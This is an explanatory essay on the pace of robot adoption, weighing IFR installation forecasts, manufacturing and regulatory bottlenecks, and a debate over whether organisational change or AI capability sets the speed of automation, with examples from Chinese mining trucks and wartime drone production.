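The IFR forecasts that annual installations will grow by about 7 per cent a year from 2026 to 2029, a rate at which they would take about ten years to double. A sudden rise in orders wouldn't quickly change the number of robots in use either. If factories installed 1.2 million robots a year from 2027, nearly twice the number forecast for 2026, they would have about 8 million in use at the end of 2029, compared with just under 7 million in the forecast.

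A robot assembly plant may take one or two years to build, and a chip plant three or more. Manufacturers also have to wait for parts such as precision gearboxes and magnets. Regulators can stop a fleet's growth for months, as China's did with robotaxis in 2026.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capabilities. On this view, a factory with an excellent robot still has to redesign its line, retrain its staff, satisfy its insurer and wait for its old equipment to wear out.

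Binder accepts that such delays exist but thinks they would only postpone rapid growth. He argues that if one country banned the robots, another would allow them and soon have a much larger industrial base. His argument is strong over decades but weaker over a few years, because a country that wanted the robots would still have to build the factories.

The IFR assumes in its forecast that robots will keep improving gradually and that factories will keep buying them for the usual reasons, such as labour shortages. That has been roughly right so far, although the forecast for 2025 was too low. The forecast is of little use for predicting a world in which a robot could do any manual job, because there are no sales data from such a world.

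Organisations can change within a few years when a machine already works and the buyer badly wants it. In China's coal mines, an old and dangerous industry, the number of driverless trucks doubled about every 11 months for five years, once the trucks matched human drivers and saved several salaries each. Drone production has grown even faster because of war. Ukraine and Russia went from very few small attack drones in 2022 to a planned output of more than 13 million in 2026. Those drones are simple, and their makers rely heavily on Chinese parts, so a humanoid with dozens of precision joints would be much harder to produce in such numbers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan assume that organisations change slowly even when the machines work. Robot purchases outside China fit that assumption, since factories there bought almost the same number in 2025 as in 2024.
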